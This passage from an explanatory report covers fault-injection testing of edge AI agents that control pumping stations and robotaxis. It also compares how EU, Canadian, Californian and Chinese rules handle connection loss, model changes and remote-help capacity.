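| Heat | Run the device at 48°C for at least two hours | Decisions slow down once the chip is hot |
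| Low battery | Start at 10% charge with no mains power | Too little energy remains to close a valve |
| Faulty sensor | Freeze the level reading at 80 cubic metres | The agent trusts a reading that never changes |

Freezing the sensor is a harder test than unplugging it, because software can easily detect a missing reading.

Faults that are harmless alone can be serious together. Suppose a watchdog restarts the station's computer whenever a decision takes longer than 20 seconds. Heat alone causes no trouble, because the model runs in the cloud. A lost link alone causes none either, because the local model decides in 15 seconds on a cool chip. With both faults, the local model needs 24 seconds on the hot chip, so the watchdog keeps restarting the computer.

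Five faults can occur in 31 combinations, including each fault alone. If a trial takes two hours and engineers repeat each combination ten times, they need 31 × 10 × 2 = 620 hours, or about 26 days on one device. Testing only single faults and pairs takes 300 hours. Engineers can then add larger combinations of faults that share a cause. For example, a power cut can disable the mobile network, the mains supply and a cooling fan at once.

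### What to record

Engineers should record four results in every trial:

- the time from the fault until the machine reaches a safe state
- the number of actions missing from the log
- the number of decisions that missed their deadline
- the number of needless stops, when the machine could safely have continued

The longest time a station takes to reach a safe state matters more than the average. If the tank overflows after 20 minutes, a station that usually stops the pump in 3 minutes but once took 25 has failed the test. Engineers can find missing log entries by comparing the log with the relay's counter. To identify needless stops, they can repeat the simulation without the stop and see whether anything goes wrong.

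These results should stay separate. A filling station that stopped at every brief network fault would do well on the first three measures but would often leave its customers without water.

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% (the usual 95% upper confidence limit). If the tested fault occurred once a month at each of 1,000 stations, that rate would mean about ten failures a month.

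### Why a fleet needs its own exercise

A fleet can fail even if every device in it has passed its own test, because the devices share things that those tests leave out, such as a message broker, a mobile network, remote helpers and repair crews. During the San Francisco blackout, the self-driving cars could drive but had to wait for remote helpers to answer them.

The hypothetical robotaxi company, whose 70 helpers together handle 140 requests a minute, could rehearse a blackout without blocking a street. It could send the helpers recorded requests at 200 a minute, without warning them, and measure how long each request waits. A reserve team would have to answer the real cars during the test.

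A rehearsal with a tenth of the fleet can mislead because it would produce only 20 requests a minute, which 70 helpers could answer without a queue. If the company also reduced the team to 7, who could answer 14 requests a minute, the backlog would grow by 6 a minute. After ten minutes, a new request would wait 60 ÷ 14 = 4.3 minutes, as in the full-sized surge. But a tenth of the cars would not overload a mobile mast or use up all the tow trucks, so those need a separate check.

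The exercise should continue after the link returns. If 1,000 pumping stations each stored 43 megabytes of logs a day, a 12-hour outage would leave them with 21.5 gigabytes to send together. A server that accepts 12.5 megabytes a second would need about 29 minutes to receive the logs, which would lengthen the audit gap. Stations should therefore send their current state first and old logs afterwards.

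### What existing benchmarks leave out

Tian and colleagues argue that common agent benchmarks, such as AgentBench and GAIA, use idealized, unchanging test environments. They want benchmarks for edge agents to score energy use, memory pressure and failures under intermittent connectivity as well as accuracy.

Some of the experiments described earlier cover parts of this. Shaw put a permission service through 13 kinds of fault, including partitions. AsyncShield tested a simulated robot on a network with brief outages, and ThermE heated a real computer for 150 minutes. None of these experiments combined a lost link, heat and a low battery in one agent that controlled a machine. A fuller benchmark would combine them, include outages long enough for leases to expire, and penalize needless stops.

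### Advice from Canada and the United States

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's guidance on edge AI, which took effect on 15 July 2026, is advisory. It ends with an exercise in which an organization picks one real device and answers four questions about it. The answers below are for the pumping station.

| Question | Answer at the pumping station |
|---|---|
| What does the device decide by itself? | When to start and stop the pump |
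| Which inputs influence those decisions? | The level sensor, the planner's orders and the stored rules |
| What happens if it fails or an attacker takes control? | The tank overflows or runs dry |
| What is the fallback if the AI stops or becomes untrustworthy? | A float switch cuts the power, and a worker can run the pump by hand |

If the inputs are weak, the Centre advises better checks and monitoring. If the consequences are severe and the fallback is weak, it advises starting with safety mechanisms, separate networks and human override. The exercise needs few resources and is a good way to find a missing float switch, but only a physical test would reveal that a decision takes 24 seconds on a hot chip.

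The Centre also wants organizations to find every point where AI affects physical equipment, work out the worst outcome at each one, and confirm that a safe fallback exists "that does not rely on the AI itself". By this standard, switching to a smaller local model during an outage is not enough, because the smaller model is also AI. The guidance recommends tests under abnormal conditions before live use, but doesn't specify a number of trials or a pass mark.

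The Centre lists *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, as further reading. Neither the American principles nor the Canadian guidance is law. Operational technology means the computers and equipment that control physical processes, so the American principles suit a pumping station or a factory. The Canadian guidance has a section on such equipment but also covers phones, medical devices and vehicles.

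### Which rules are binding, and from when

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| California's new regulations for driverless vehicles | April 2026, with some parts later |
| EU Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| China's safety standard for automated driving | 1 July 2027 |
| EU AI Act, duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| California's Senate Bill 1246 | July 2028 |
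| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk AI in products other than machinery | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July and now in force, postponed the two AI Act dates. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the delay gives time to prepare the necessary standards. The Parliament narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only assists users or improves performance does not automatically count as high-risk if its failure would not endanger anyone.

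KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the requirements for high-risk AI in machines will appear only in the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has to add them through a delegated act, a detailed rule that it adopts under powers granted by an existing law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the change, lists the parts of the AI Act that the Commission must carry over, including duties on risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents.

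Until the delegated act applies, machine makers have to meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements without these additions. In the meantime, they may use the AI Act's technical standards to show that they comply, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. EUROGIP notes that the effect of the new approach will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

The same agent could fall under different rules depending on how a company sells and uses it. An agent built into a pump would probably come under the Machinery Regulation. A separate program that keeps a public waterworks safe could instead be subject to the AI Act's December 2027 date, because the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses includes safety components in the water supply.

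### California after the blackout

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had been revising its rules since 2024, well before the blackout, and adopted the revised rules on 28 April 2026. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Local officials can also close an area to driverless vehicles, and a company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of receiving the message. A car that has lost its connection could not receive that instruction, so it would need its own fallback.

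A company must complete 50,000 test miles with ordinary-sized vehicles before it can get each further permit. It must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. Test miles are a poor substitute for fault injection, because a car can drive 50,000 miles without a blackout occurring.

The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes the new reporting duties. Companies must report each "immobilization", including how long it lasted, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle and whether other cars from the same company were immobilized at the same time. They must also describe how their cars reach a minimal risk condition, but this requirement falls short of the minimum standard Smith has called for.

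The definition of immobilization would exclude most of the 1,593 stops in the San Francisco blackout. A stop counts only if the car is in a travel lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, on site or remotely. At most, the 63 or so stops that ended in a retrieval would count. Waiting for remote advice alone does not count as immobilization, but the Public Utilities Commission's two-minute measure does include these delays.

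The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, operating area or hours. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke a permit. Later in 2026, it barred Waymo's cars from freeways after some drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Those incidents did not involve lost connections.

California does not yet require companies to send anyone to a stalled car (Conklin, 2026, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*). Senate Bill 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September, will change that in July 2028. *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous* (SFCTA, 2026) lists the law's main requirements: companies will have to send a local technician when emergency officials ask for one, tell cities and counties when an outage affects their vehicles,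 and report their response times every quarter. If a car blocks emergency vehicles for more than 30 minutes after such a request, the company could be fined up to $10,000 per car.

An earlier version of the bill addressed the queue for remote help more directly. According to CalMatters, it would have required enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions. The SFCTA's summary of the signed law does not list this requirement.

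### China after the Wuhan stoppage

China froze new robotaxi licences within about a month of the Wuhan stoppage, but its permanent rules will take longer. On 4 August 2026, the government announced a mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 vehicles. Manufacturers will have to test their systems in simulation, at test sites and on roads, and manage safety throughout a vehicle's life, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The standard also requires a way to override and deactivate the system, as CNA's *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports.

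Neither article connects the standard to Wuhan or mentions lost connections. The June draft would have required cars to reach a safer place without outside help. If the final text keeps that requirement, it will address the problem more directly than California's rules on phone calls and technicians.

### Who is responsible when somebody changes the model

Several companies usually contribute to an edge agent. A sensible division of the engineering work, which may differ from the legal one, would be:

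| Party | What it should answer for |
|---|---|
| Model developer | How the published model behaves, and which compressed versions it has tested |
| Device maker | Speed when hot, battery life and the reliability of the relay |
| Integrator, which combines the parts into a product | The exact build, the limits outside the model and the fault-injection tests |
| Operator | Updates, leases, staff, the site and fleet exercises |

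California's law on driverless vehicles places most duties on the "manufacturer". This can be the company that built the vehicle with the self-driving technology or one that installed it later, according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). The Canadian Centre warns that edge AI shifts more responsibility to the organization that deploys it.

If an operator changes the model after testing, the version in use may be untested. Suppose a developer tests a 16-bit model, and an integrator compresses it to 8 bits and tests the result at the pumping station. A year later, the operator installs a 4-bit copy to free memory. The developer and the integrator both have valid test reports, but nobody has tested the 4-bit version that now controls the pump.

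The Machinery Regulation covers part of this gap by placing the manufacturer's duties on anyone who substantially modifies a machine, including by digital means. But a change counts as substantial only if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a hazard or increases a risk enough to need new protective measures. An operator may not know whether a 4-bit copy creates such a hazard or risk until someone has tested it, so an operator that skips the test could take on the manufacturer's duties without realizing it.

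The Canadian Centre recommends that an organization keep a list of its models, their origins and their versions, update it after every change, and allow only approved and signed models to run. The purchase contract could also require whoever changes the model to repeat the fault-injection tests. Limits outside the model make retesting easier, because a float switch works the same way with any model. But the new model still needs tests for mistakes that the float switch can't prevent, such as leaving the tank empty.

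Regulators could also require approval for such changes. For autonomous vehicles, California already requires a modified permit for seven kinds of change, including a new automation level and different days of operation, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). A similar rule for edge agents could cover replacing or recompressing a model.

### How strict should the rules be?

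Supporters of stricter rules emphasize the burden on people who never chose to use the machine. Senator Dave Cortese, the bill's author, argues in *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Advances, Putting Autonomous Vehicle Companies on the Hook* that emergency crews should not have to wait on hold or work out how to move a car they cannot operate. Companies also have a weak incentive to pay for staff who are idle on most days, because other people bear much of the harm when a surge comes.

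Waymo told the Public Utilities Commission in January 2026 that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for its rulemaking to address. The company argued that its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals correctly and that it had already made improvements. It also pointed to its 24-hour incident team.

Waymo's argument would be stronger if outsiders could check whether the improvements are sufficient. Some of the improvements apply only to dark traffic signals. In July, five months after the filing, dozens of Waymo's cars got stuck in San Francisco because of crowds and traffic around a fireworks show.

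Critics of Senate Bill 1246 had better arguments against particular requirements. In *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, Reason Foundation objected to an early draft that required one remote worker for every three vehicles, regardless of how often the vehicles needed help. The hypothetical company with 4,000 cars would have needed 1,333 people on duty, who could have answered 2,666 requests a minute, about 13 times as many as the surge produced. The foundation wanted the state to evaluate the DMV's new rules before adding more.

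The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance similarly warned that companies might send emergency officials so many notices about minor faults that the officials would have less time for other work. The June version of the bill defined a fleetwide emergency as any event that could affect multiple vehicles with the same software or communications system.

Strict approval rules can also delay repairs. Covington notes that a modified permit in California can require more test miles and documents, so companies have to plan for the wait. If every software change needed a modified permit, a fix might not arrive before the next blackout. Regulators could avoid this by allowing urgent safety fixes immediately and requiring the full tests soon afterwards.

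Rules about results are probably better than rules about staffing. A regulator could require each company to rehearse a surge in requests for help every year and publish the longest wait for an answer. The company could then decide whether to hire more helpers, speed up their answers or build cars that need less help. The published wait would also show outsiders whether the company had enough capacity, which San Francisco's supervisors could not learn from Waymo.
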